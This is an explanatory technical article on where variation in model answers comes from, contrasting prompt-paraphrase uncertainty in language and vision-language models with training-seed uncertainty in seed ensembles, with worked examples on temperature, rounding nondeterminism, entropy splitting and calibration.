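# Uncertainty from prompt wording in language and vision-language models, and how it differs from training-seed uncertainty

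## Where variation in a model's answers comes from

A language model takes a text prompt and replies with more text, while a vision-language model takes an image as well as a prompt. Either can change its answer when someone rewords a question without altering its meaning, a tendency researchers call prompt sensitivity. This makes answers less dependable, but researchers can also use it to estimate how uncertain an answer is, by asking the same question in several wordings and seeing how much the answers disagree. An older method in image classification looks similar: researchers train the same network several times from different random starting points and compare the predictions. The two methods measure different things, so interpreting a number from either requires knowing what varied and what stayed fixed.

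*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model, was asked the same question in two wordings about the same photograph. The model answered yes to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and no to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" Random sampling was off both times.

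An image classifier is a network that receives a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose a laboratory trains one to name butterfly species, then trains it again, changing only the training seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the photographs and the initial values of the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network computes. Both copies get 95% of a test set right, but given a picture of a faded specimen, one returns "monarch" and the other "viceroy", a similar-looking species. The classifier receives no text prompt, so the disagreement comes from the copies' different weights and not from wording.

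### Four things that can vary

Training a model with the same recipe but different random seeds produces different weights. A set of models trained this way is a seed ensemble, and the variation in their predictions for a fixed input is training-seed uncertainty.

A paraphrase is a rewording of a prompt that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Paraphrase uncertainty is the part of the variation in a model's answers that comes from differences in wording.

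With most language models, the software also picks each piece of the answer at random, using probabilities that the model supplies. Sampling uncertainty is the variation these random picks cause when someone repeats the same prompt. The last source is numerical noise, which consists of small rounding differences in the arithmetic that depend on the hardware and how busy it is.

| Source | Language model in service | Image classifier after training |
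|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed, until the provider changes the version | Fixed |
| Wording | Varies with whoever writes the prompt | None: the input is a picture |
| Random draw | Present, unless somebody can switch it off | None: the highest-scoring label wins |
| Numerical noise | Present | Present |

Apart from rounding differences, a trained classifier returns the same label for the same photograph every time. Running one copy therefore can't reveal its training-seed uncertainty, and the laboratory in the example discovered it only because it had trained a second copy. Hardly anyone outside the provider of a commercial language model can train another copy, but anyone with access can reword a question ten times in a few minutes to see whether the answer changes.

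### From prompt to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Tokens in Anthropic's Claude models average about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. One-word answers are produced the same way. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, stress that a model asked for a fixed label still predicts tokens rather than looking the label up in an internal table of classes.

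Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the pick. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. The probability of token i is therefore

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are in play and that the logit of "yes" is higher by 2.2. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 90% and 10%. A temperature of 2 halves the gap to 1.1 and gives 75% and 25%, while a temperature of 0.5 doubles it to 4.4 and gives about 99% and 1%. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token takes all the probability. At exactly zero the formula would require a division by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the top token, which programmers call greedy decoding.

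Greedy decoding does not remove the effect of prompt wording, because the model computes its logits from the whole prompt, and rewording the prompt changes its tokens. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 0.4 higher than the logit for "no" under wording A and 0.4 lower under wording B. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "yes" in about 60% of draws under wording A and about 40% under wording B, a difference that someone who asks only a few times could easily miss. At temperature zero, it answers "yes" every time under wording A and "no" every time under wording B. Greedy decoding removes the sampling uncertainty, but it also turns a modest shift in probability into a complete reversal of the answer. The butterfly answers also came from greedy decoding, so on their own they do not show how far apart the underlying probabilities were.

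Some current commercial models do not offer temperature zero. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, for an earlier model in the same line, allows only a value of 1.0 or none. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI lists the temperature of its Kimi K2.6 as something users cannot modify. Fable 5.2 can also produce reasoning before the answer, which users cannot disable, and the random choice of each token in that reasoning can change the answer. If someone tries two wordings once each on such a model and gets different answers, they cannot tell whether the wording or random sampling caused the difference. They need several answers per wording to separate the two.

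### Numerical noise

Setting the temperature to zero, where the setting is available, does not guarantee identical text. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) says only that the greedy choice "is, or should be, deterministic", and Anthropic warns users that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A large network performs an enormous number of such additions for every token.

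Barrie and colleagues attribute changes in the order of addition between requests to parallel processors and mixed-precision arithmetic, among other things. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes them more narrowly to batch size. A processor that runs the same calculation in the same configuration generally reproduces the result exactly. But servers process requests from several users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds, so the reply to one user depends slightly on how many other requests there are at the time.

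Thinking Machines tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This is fairly strong evidence for the explanation, at least on that set-up, because removing the suspected cause removed the whole effect.

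Rounding can change a token only if the disturbance it causes is larger than the logit margin, the gap between the raw scores of the top two candidates (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*). The paper also notes that the disturbance repeats exactly for a given batch shape, so it reflects a small set of alternative calculations rather than random noise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a compatible result for token probabilities, where the effect is negligible near 0 and 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding therefore won't change a one-word answer with a large margin. A long answer is more vulnerable because it contains many tokens, some with small margins, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

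Rewording has no comparable ceiling. It changes the input itself, and the logits can move by much more than a rounding error.

### How studies divide the sources

Published work does not always divide these sources of variation in the same way, which matters when comparing results. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, distinguish "paraphrase inconsistency" from "randomness inconsistency", which includes both the random draw and rounding errors. Barrie and colleagues describe wording, sampling and hardware noise as three separate causes, but their score for repeated runs of one prompt combines sampling and hardware noise, since both can differ from run to run. Combining the two is probably harmless at ordinary temperatures, because the draw can change an answer even when the margin is wide. At temperature zero, any remaining variation between runs is numerical.

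Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, also vary the weights. They change the wording, the weights or the draw while holding the other two fixed. For wording, they collect one model's greedy answers to several paraphrases. For weights, they collect greedy answers to one prompt from copies of a model with different adapters, small sets of extra weights that they trained with different seeds. For the draw, they give one model the same prompt repeatedly. They caution that the three resulting numbers do not add up to a total. For example, an ambiguous prompt can spread the model's probability over several answers and so increase the variation between draws too.

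### Entropy, and two kinds of uncertainty

Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a set of answers is. If p is the share of each distinct answer, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. When 90% of the answers are "yes" and 10% are "no", the entropy is 0.325 nats. An even split gives 0.693, the most that two answers can give, and complete agreement gives zero.

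The shares can come from the model's token probabilities, from repeated draws, or from a paraphrase ensemble, which is the set of answers that one fixed model gives to several paraphrases of the same question. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a paraphrase ensemble and count a question as stable under rewording when the entropy is zero. A pooled entropy of 0.693 can arise when ten wordings each produce "yes" in half of their draws and "no" in the other half, or when five wordings always produce "yes" and five always produce "no". Telling these cases apart requires splitting the variation into a part between wordings and a part within them.

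Statisticians also classify uncertainty by whether it can be reduced. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, so more data or a better model could reduce it. For example, a classifier may be uncertain about a rare butterfly because its training set had only five pictures of the species. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however good the model is, as when a photograph is too blurred to show the one marking that separates two species.

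In language the distinction is harder to apply. Taparia and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?" It consistently answered "The Gangster", which was marked wrong because the test set's answer is "The Kentuckian". Perhaps the model lacked the fact, which would make the problem epistemic. But "first movie" could mean either the actor's first credited role or his earliest appearance on screen, so the question itself may have more than one answer. Taparia and colleagues cite Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), who argue that in open-ended, interactive language tasks the classical definitions "contradict each other and lose their meaning".

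The four sources do not divide neatly into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A model may answer paraphrases of a question differently because its knowledge is unreliable (epistemic), or because the question has two readings and each wording favours a different one (aleatoric). It is safer to report what varied in a measurement than to label the result epistemic or aleatoric from the method alone.

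### Calibration and AUROC

An uncertainty score is useful if it tends to be higher when the model is wrong. One of two common ways to check this is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence each, it is well calibrated at that level if 90 are correct and overconfident if only 70 are. Entropy is not a probability, so checking calibration requires either converting it into a confidence or using another measure, such as the share of paraphrases that gave the most common answer.

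The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. For example, if two wrong answers have entropies of 0.69 and 0.33 and two correct ones have 0.50 and 0, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible wrong-correct pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and ranking every wrong answer above every correct one gives 1.

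A confidence score can be well calibrated but have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. For example, a model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its wrong answers get the same confidence as its right ones.

### One answer and a test score

The variation described so far is in single answers. Much published work instead reports the change in a model's score on a whole test set, which can be small even when many answers change. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right under wording A. If wording B makes 50 of the correct answers wrong and 50 of the wrong answers correct, the score is 80% both times, although 100 answers changed. If wording B instead makes 50 correct answers wrong and only 10 wrong answers correct, fewer answers change, but the score drops to 76%.

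The other sources of variation can also change a score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that even under greedy decoding, changing the processor type, processor count or batch size can alter measured accuracy. On a 30-question test, one answer changing from right to wrong lowers accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

Knowing how much the score varies may be enough to choose between two models, but someone deciding whether to rely on a particular answer needs to know how much the answers to that question vary. A steady score can hide this variation. For example, the two butterfly classifiers both got 95% of their test set right, but if they made their errors on different photographs, they disagree about one photograph in ten.

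## Measuring training-seed uncertainty

Researchers in image classification have measured training-seed uncertainty using anywhere from five to tens of thousands of copies of a network. Few organisations train the same large language model twice, but some families of smaller models now exist in several copies that differ only in the training seed.

### What the seed controls

A seed can fix the initial weights, the order of the training images, and the random choices in augmentation and dropout. Augmentation randomly alters the training images. For example, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, flipped images at random, shifted them slightly and blanked out a small square. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. A single seed often fixes all four,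 but an experimenter can give each its own seed and vary one at a time.

Training twice with the same seed does not always produce the same weights, because rounding differences arise in training as they do when a finished model answers. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) started runs from identical weights and used identical batches of images. Networks trained on graphics processors still made slightly different predictions, while those trained on Google's TPU chips made identical ones. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) also attributes differences between runs with the same seed to the order in which parallel operations finish.

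Training can greatly magnify a tiny difference. Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single bit in a network's initial weights and got as much disagreement between runs as when they varied every source of randomness. Jordan replicated this, although the result depended on how long training lasted. Studies conflict over which source of randomness matters most. Fort and colleagues found that initial weights had a larger effect than data order, while Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found the reverse. This sensitivity may help explain the conflict, because if almost any early disturbance can change the outcome of training, its source may matter little.

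### Why equally accurate copies disagree

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the training images. The loss of a simple linear classifier has one lowest point, and every run ends there. Jordan repeatedly trained such a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was below 0.01 percentage points. A neural network's loss has many low points, so two runs can end with different weights. These can fit the training images about equally well but classify a new image differently, because the training data doesn't fully determine how to classify it.

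In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman retrained a small network 100 times from different initial weights and found 32 distinct minima with about the same test error, as Hsu and Calmon recount in *Rashomon Capacity* (2022).

Fort and colleagues found that the loss rises and then falls along a straight line between the weights of two such solutions. A curved path of low loss also connects them. Accuracy stays fairly constant along this path, but the predictions on individual images change, so the two networks are different functions with similar accuracy.

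Fort and colleagues also tested ways to use less compute by getting several networks from one training run, such as saving snapshots during training or moving the finished weights in random directions. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and showed them photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten categories. Independent runs had a disagreement score of 0.384, compared with 0.153 for snapshots from one run and between 0.034 and 0.155 for networks sampled around one solution. The snapshots and sampled networks had stayed close to a single solution. A recent review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still uses this account to explain why seed ensembles do better than methods that explore around one solution.

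### Splitting the entropy

The usual measurement goes as follows.

1. Train S copies of the network with the same recipe and data but different seeds.
2. Give every copy the same image and record its probabilities for all the classes, not only its top label.
3. Average the probabilities class by class. The class with the highest average is the ensemble's answer.
4. Compute the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is the total uncertainty.
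5. Compute the entropy of each copy's own probabilities and average the S results.
6. Subtract the second figure from the first. The remainder is the disagreement between copies.

If p_s is the set of probabilities from copy s and p̄ is the average, then

H(p̄) = (1/S) Σ H(p_s) + (1/S) Σ KL(p_s ‖ p̄)

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are the same. Statisticians call the last term the mutual information between the label and the choice of copy, because it measures how much the label depends on which copy someone happens to use.

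Suppose three copies of the butterfly classifier see the faded specimen, and only "monarch" and "viceroy" are in play.

| | Probability of "monarch" | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from the average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Copy 2 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.092 |
| Copy 3 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.551 |
| Mean of the three | 0.60 | 0.384 | 0.289 |

The entropy of the averaged probabilities, 60% and 40%, is 0.673 nats. The copies' own entropies average 0.384 nats. The difference, 0.289 nats, measures their disagreement. If all three copies instead give a blurred photograph 60% "monarch", the total is also 0.673 nats, but the disagreement is zero. The averaged probabilities are the same for both photographs, so they don't show whether the copies disagree.

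Papers calculate disagreement in different ways. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) adds up the divergences without dividing by the number of copies, which would give 0.868 here. Fort and colleagues' printed formula for their house-number scores is also a sum. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) takes the mean and multiplies it by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of copies, because a small ensemble tends to understate the disagreement among all the copies that the recipe could produce. This would turn 0.289 into 0.434, but the correction is approximate and works best when the copies' predictions are close together, which these are not.

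The mean entropy of the copies and the disagreement between them don't necessarily measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively, although many researchers interpret them that way. Three copies may all give a probability of about 60% because the photograph is blurred, or because none of them had enough pictures of viceroys to learn from.

### Deep ensembles

Researchers had long combined networks to raise accuracy, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed combining them to estimate uncertainty as well. "Deep ensemble" became the usual name for a seed ensemble of neural networks. They trained every copy on the whole training set instead of following the older practice of drawing a random sample for each copy. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and sampling made the results worse in their experiments. They recommended five copies.

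On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one network mislabelled 22.2% of test images. Averaging the predictions of five networks reduced this to 19.1%, and averaging ten reduced it to 18.7%. The computation and storage an ensemble needs grow in direct proportion to its size, so the second five networks needed as much as the first five but removed far fewer errors. Five is still a common choice, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

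Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. A good uncertainty estimate should be higher on the letters, since no answer can be right. The entropy of the ensemble's predictions rose as they added networks, and it rose much faster than with the main alternative, which runs a single network repeatedly with dropout left on. The dropout method still gave very confident predictions for some letters. They got similar results when they trained on one set of photographs and tested on another, and when they trained on dogs and tested on everything else in ImageNet.

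The copies agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1. They had all learned from the same digits, so they made the same mistake, and measuring their disagreement did not reveal it.

### Test scores and individual images

Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 500 different seeds and found that accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%. Training longer did not narrow the spread. A researcher who compares two methods with one run each could easily mistake a gap of 0.5 percentage points for an improvement.

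Jordan tested whether runs with higher test scores had produced better networks. Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at four training lengths, with 60,000 runs at each. At the longest, the average accuracy was 94.42%, the standard deviation was 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. From the same data, Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images, so almost all of the spread in scores was luck with those particular test images.

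Networks did differ in quality in three exceptional cases: when they had trained only briefly, when they were copies of BERT-Large (an older language model) trained further on a small task, and when they were tested on images unlike their training data. Across 1,000 ImageNet runs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object.

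Individual images behave differently from the average. One CIFAR-10 test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the 60,000 runs and another in 60.7%. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Jordan calls such errors independent, which can mislead. Knowing that a run failed on one image barely helps predict its result on another, but different runs can still fail on the same image. Two random runs would both get the first image wrong about 41% of the time because it is hard.

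In a two-class problem, copies should disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. This follows from a regularity that Jiang and colleagues found in 2021. Among the images that a share q of the copies label "cat", about a share q really are cats. On these images, a random copy misses a cat with probability q(1 − q) and calls something else a cat with probability q(1 − q), so its error rate is 2q(1 − q). Two random copies also give different labels with probability 2q(1 − q). If the butterfly classifiers followed this rule, they would disagree on one photograph in twenty. They would disagree on twice as many if they never made the same mistake.

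The rule also predicts how much test scores vary. Each image contributes a variance of q(1 − q), which is half its error rate. If errors are independent, the variance of the score on n test images is roughly the error rate divided by 2n. A 5% error rate on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Jordan checked this on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 categories, and the formula accounted for 99.6% of the differences between them. For more than two classes, Jordan proved only a lower bound.

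### Choosing among near-equal models

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with similar overall performance give conflicting predictions for the same case. Hsu and Calmon give the example of a lender whose model refuses an applicant, although an equally accurate model from the same development process would have approved the loan. Companies face this problem when they replace a model with a retrained one. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that changes in predictions without any gain in accuracy, which engineers call churn, can disrupt the systems built around the old model.

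In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. In each pool they varied either one of the initial weights, the data order and the dropout, or all three. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 85.7% and 86.8% in every pool, with a standard deviation of at most half a point. They then kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set distance of the best, at most three points, and calculated the share of test images on which at least two of them disagreed. This share, which they call ambiguity, reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and mostly stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST.

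The 50% figure counts an image as ambiguous if even one of as many as 100 networks disagrees with the rest, so adding networks can raise this figure but not lower it. If the rule that disagreement matches the error rate holds here, two networks picked at random from the pool would differ on only about 14% of the images. Reports of ambiguity should therefore include the number of models.

The source of randomness made little difference on these image sets, but on tables of numbers, varying the initial weights caused the most disagreement. Apicella and colleagues used a different kind of network for the tables, so they could not tell whether the data or the network caused this difference.

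Counting labels can also exaggerate disagreement because a small shift in probability can change the top label, as in greedy decoding. Hsu and Calmon therefore use probabilities, as the entropy split does, but they choose the weight given to each model to maximize disagreement instead of weighting all models equally. They then convert the result to a scale that runs from 1, when all the models agree, to the number of classes. For the faded butterfly, this puts half the weight on copy 1 and half on copy 3, which raises the disagreement from 0.289 to 0.368 nats, or 1.44 on a scale from 1 to 2.

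### Language models and the error that copies share

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied three families of open language models trained with several seeds. Pythia has six to ten usable seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 405 million weights. DataDecide and Delphi have three seeds at each size, and the largest Delphi model has 9.7 billion weights. They tested the models on web text from August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They measured next-token probabilities in that text, not answers to questions.

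The loss of a language model is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. No model can bring this to zero, because most texts could continue in more than one way. If E is the unavoidable part, the average copy's excess loss splits in two:

(average loss of the copies − E) = (average loss of the copies − loss of the ensemble) + (loss of the ensemble − E)

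Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the first part visible because it depends on disagreement between the copies. If the copies all gave the same probabilities, pooling them would not reduce the error. The second, invisible part is the error that remains after pooling, including every mistake the copies share. The researchers pool the copies by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, which makes the visible part exactly equal to the mean divergence between the ensemble and its members. Mutual information showed similar trends.

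In the largest Pythia ensemble, the eight copies had an average loss of 0.588 nats per byte of text, and the ensemble's loss was 0.562. With the floor E set at 0.334, the average copy was 0.254 above it. Combining the copies removed 0.026 of this excess, or 0.030 after the correction for ensemble size, which is about 12%. Across the three families, this share ranged from about 5% in the smallest DataDecide models to 14% in the largest Delphi models, so disagreement between seeds reflected only a small part of these models' loss above the floor.

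These percentages depend on the floor E, which nobody can observe directly. The value used here, 0.334, is at the top of the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible. At the bottom of the range, 0.260, the visible share in the Pythia example drops from 12% to 9%. Lowering E makes the invisible part larger, so the conclusion that most of the error is shared holds across the range.

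Disagreement also shrinks as models grow, roughly in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights.

| Seed family | Exponent γ | Fall in disagreement when N grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.138 | 27% |
| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma texts | 0.152 | 30% |
| DataDecide, trained on the C4 texts | 0.162 | 31% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 37% |

The Qwen models have the lowest exponent among the public families, 0.118. Each Qwen pair consists of a Qwen2.5 model and a Qwen3 model of similar size, and the two generations differ in more than their seeds, so this exponent does not isolate the effect of the seed. The Pythia exponent depends on which runs are included. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left out runs with unusually high loss, and when they included every available run as a check, the exponent was 0.169.

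The invisible part of the error shrinks faster, by about 42% to 53% for each tenfold increase in model size in the seed families. An ensemble of larger models therefore reveals a larger share of a smaller error, although the share grows only slightly for some values of E. Given these trends, disagreement should drop from a small model to a large one, and the drop reveals little about how much error the larger copies still share.

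More disagreement between copies is not always better. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded copies during training for differing from each other, disagreement rose at every size, but the individual copies also got worse, which largely cancelled the gain from pooling them.

### Copies that share most of their training

Training several language models from scratch is expensive, so researchers often train one model most of the way and then let several copies continue separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested what this does to disagreement, using small models that predict text one byte at a time. The copies separated at different points and then saw the remaining data in different orders. The share of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent runs, was approximately

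0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the copies had in common. Sharing half of the training loses about 63% of the disagreement, and sharing 90% loses about 82%. The formula cannot hold right to the end, because copies that never separate have no disagreement at all and it predicts a loss of only 86%. The 82% is also an extrapolation, since the latest separation they tested came after 62.5% of training.

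Adapters disagree even less. Their weights are added to a frozen model, so the copies share all of the original training and can differ only in a restricted way. Pairs of LoRA adapters trained from the latest separation point disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs that continued training all their weights from the same point. By the formula, this is roughly 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models. The difference remained when the adapters were given many more weights.

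This fits the finding of Fort and colleagues that networks sampled around one solution resemble each other, and it affects how to interpret any study that varies only adapters. For example, the weight component that Taparia and colleagues measured in Gemma is probably much smaller than the variation that complete retraining would produce. Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) report good diversity and calibration from LoRA ensembles in classification. Their result does not directly conflict with this, because they compared the adapters with other copies fine-tuned from a shared model, not with models trained independently from the start.

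### Retraining noise and evaluation noise

Vision-language models also vary with the training seed. In *Learning More May Not Be Better*, Chen, Garcia and colleagues (2022) trained an earlier-generation model ten times on each of 12 tasks that combine images and text. The best and worst runs differed by more than one point on nine of the tasks. The largest gap was 2.44 points, on a task that involved finding the photograph that matches a caption.

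When a model samples its answers randomly, part of the score gap between training runs could come from the test rather than the training. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple separated these two sources in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026). They kept Qwen3-VL-8B frozen and trained only a soft prompt, one to three lists of numbers that enter the model between the image and the text as if they were extra words. The model had to find objects in specialised images after seeing ten labelled examples. It was scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards boxes drawn accurately around the right objects.

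They first trained the soft prompt with three seeds on each of eight datasets. The standard deviation across seeds averaged 28% of the mean score and ranged from 12% to 43%. On pictures of lacrosse, for instance, the three scores were 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2. They then tested one trained soft prompt per dataset three times, changing only the seed for generating the answers. The lacrosse scores were now 24.1, 24.0 and 24.0, and the largest standard deviation on any dataset was 0.51 points, so nearly all the variation had come from training.

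The results for one dataset, wb-prova, are inconsistent. The soft prompt from the first seed scored 28.8 in the retraining comparison and between 12.1 and 13.0 in the repeated tests, although both supposedly used the same image-size setting. Something other than the generation seed must have changed. The other seven datasets support the conclusion.

The researchers repeated the retraining with LoRA adapters that had matched the soft prompts' average score on the full benchmark. The adapters' scores varied less than the soft prompts' scores on six of the eight datasets, and over all eight the soft prompts' standard deviation was on average 7.9 times as large. The ratios for individual datasets are rough because each is based on only three seeds. The comparison also uses only whole-dataset scores, so the adapters' answers could still have differed between seeds on many individual objects while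 their totals stayed close.

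## Why rewording a prompt changes the answer

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why rewording a prompt changes a model's answer. For example, a small shift in probabilities can change the answer when two options are nearly tied, and the result can also depend on how a program scores the answers. More than one explanation can apply to the same question.

### Small margins

Rewording shifts the logits, and the answer flips if the shift favours the second-placed answer and is larger than the logit margin. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by a margin m under the original wording, and each rewording adds a random amount to this margin, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The answer flips with probability Φ(−m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that at least one of n independent rewordings flips it is

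1 − (1 − Φ(−m))^n

| Margin | One rewording | At least one of 5 | At least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.06% |

The share of questions that flip therefore depends on how many paraphrases someone tries. A study with 20 wordings will find more flips than one with five, even if both test the same model on the same questions. Adding networks to a pool of classifiers raises its ambiguity for the same reason.

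Rewordings by the same writer tend to resemble each other and shift the margin in similar ways. Because they are not independent, five of them will usually produce fewer flips than the table suggests. The original wording is also only one of many possible, so its margin may be unusually large or small.

If each question's margin shifts in its own way, a wording that helps with one question should hurt with another. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested this with four open models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights, fine-tuned in various ways, on 11 datasets. Each dataset had 5 to 15 human-written prompt templates (fixed texts with a slot for the question). Sadrieh measured the gap between the best and worst template on each question, averaged these gaps, and compared the average with the gap between the best and worst template on the whole dataset. The two are equal if the same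 templates are best and worst on every question. On average, the dataset gap was 54% smaller, so more than half of the sensitivity depended on which template was paired with which question. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, it was only 15% smaller, because a few templates did badly on nearly all the questions. Adding templates can only widen the gap on a single question, so datasets with 15 templates are hard to compare with those that have five.

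### How far rewording moves the internal state

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers that the next layer uses. The last token's final hidden state determines the logits.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces one case in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Five wordings of a counting instruction produced three answers: 14, 8 and the correct 10. Applying the output layer to an intermediate state gives a rough idea of which answer the model would give at that point. Just before layer 26, this method gave 10 both for the wording whose final answer was 14 and for one whose final answer was 10. For a third wording it gave 8, but the final answer was 10. Rewording changed the computation, but the leading number at one layer was not enough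 to predict the final answer.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a more general account. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two wordings produce at some layer, and let p(y | h) be the probability of the correct answer token y. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the model by a straight line around h₀:

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

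The gradient ∇log p lists how fast the log probability changes as each number in the state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two lists like these is never larger than the product of their lengths, so approximately

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the right-hand side is close to zero, the two wordings must give the answer nearly the same probability. A large right-hand side does not guarantee that the probabilities differ. For example, with a gradient of length 0.1 and states 70 apart, the log probability could change by up to 7 nats, but would not change at all if the state moved at right angles to the gradient.

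Liu and Chu computed this bound for 11 older open models with up to 4 billion weights, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each dataset. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance between the two states grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the bound rose. By contrast, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 moved images of the same category closer together through most of its layers. In Liu and Chu's view, language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, which makes different answers possible.

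The comparison between the classifier and the language model is weaker than it looks. The classifier's vectors were scaled to length 1 before distances were measured, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The language model's distances exceed 2, so its states cannot have been scaled the same way. Hidden states in such models usually get longer with depth, which alone would increase the distances. A fairer test would scale both and check whether two wordings of one question are closer together than two different questions. The straight-line approximation is also least reliable when the states are far apart.

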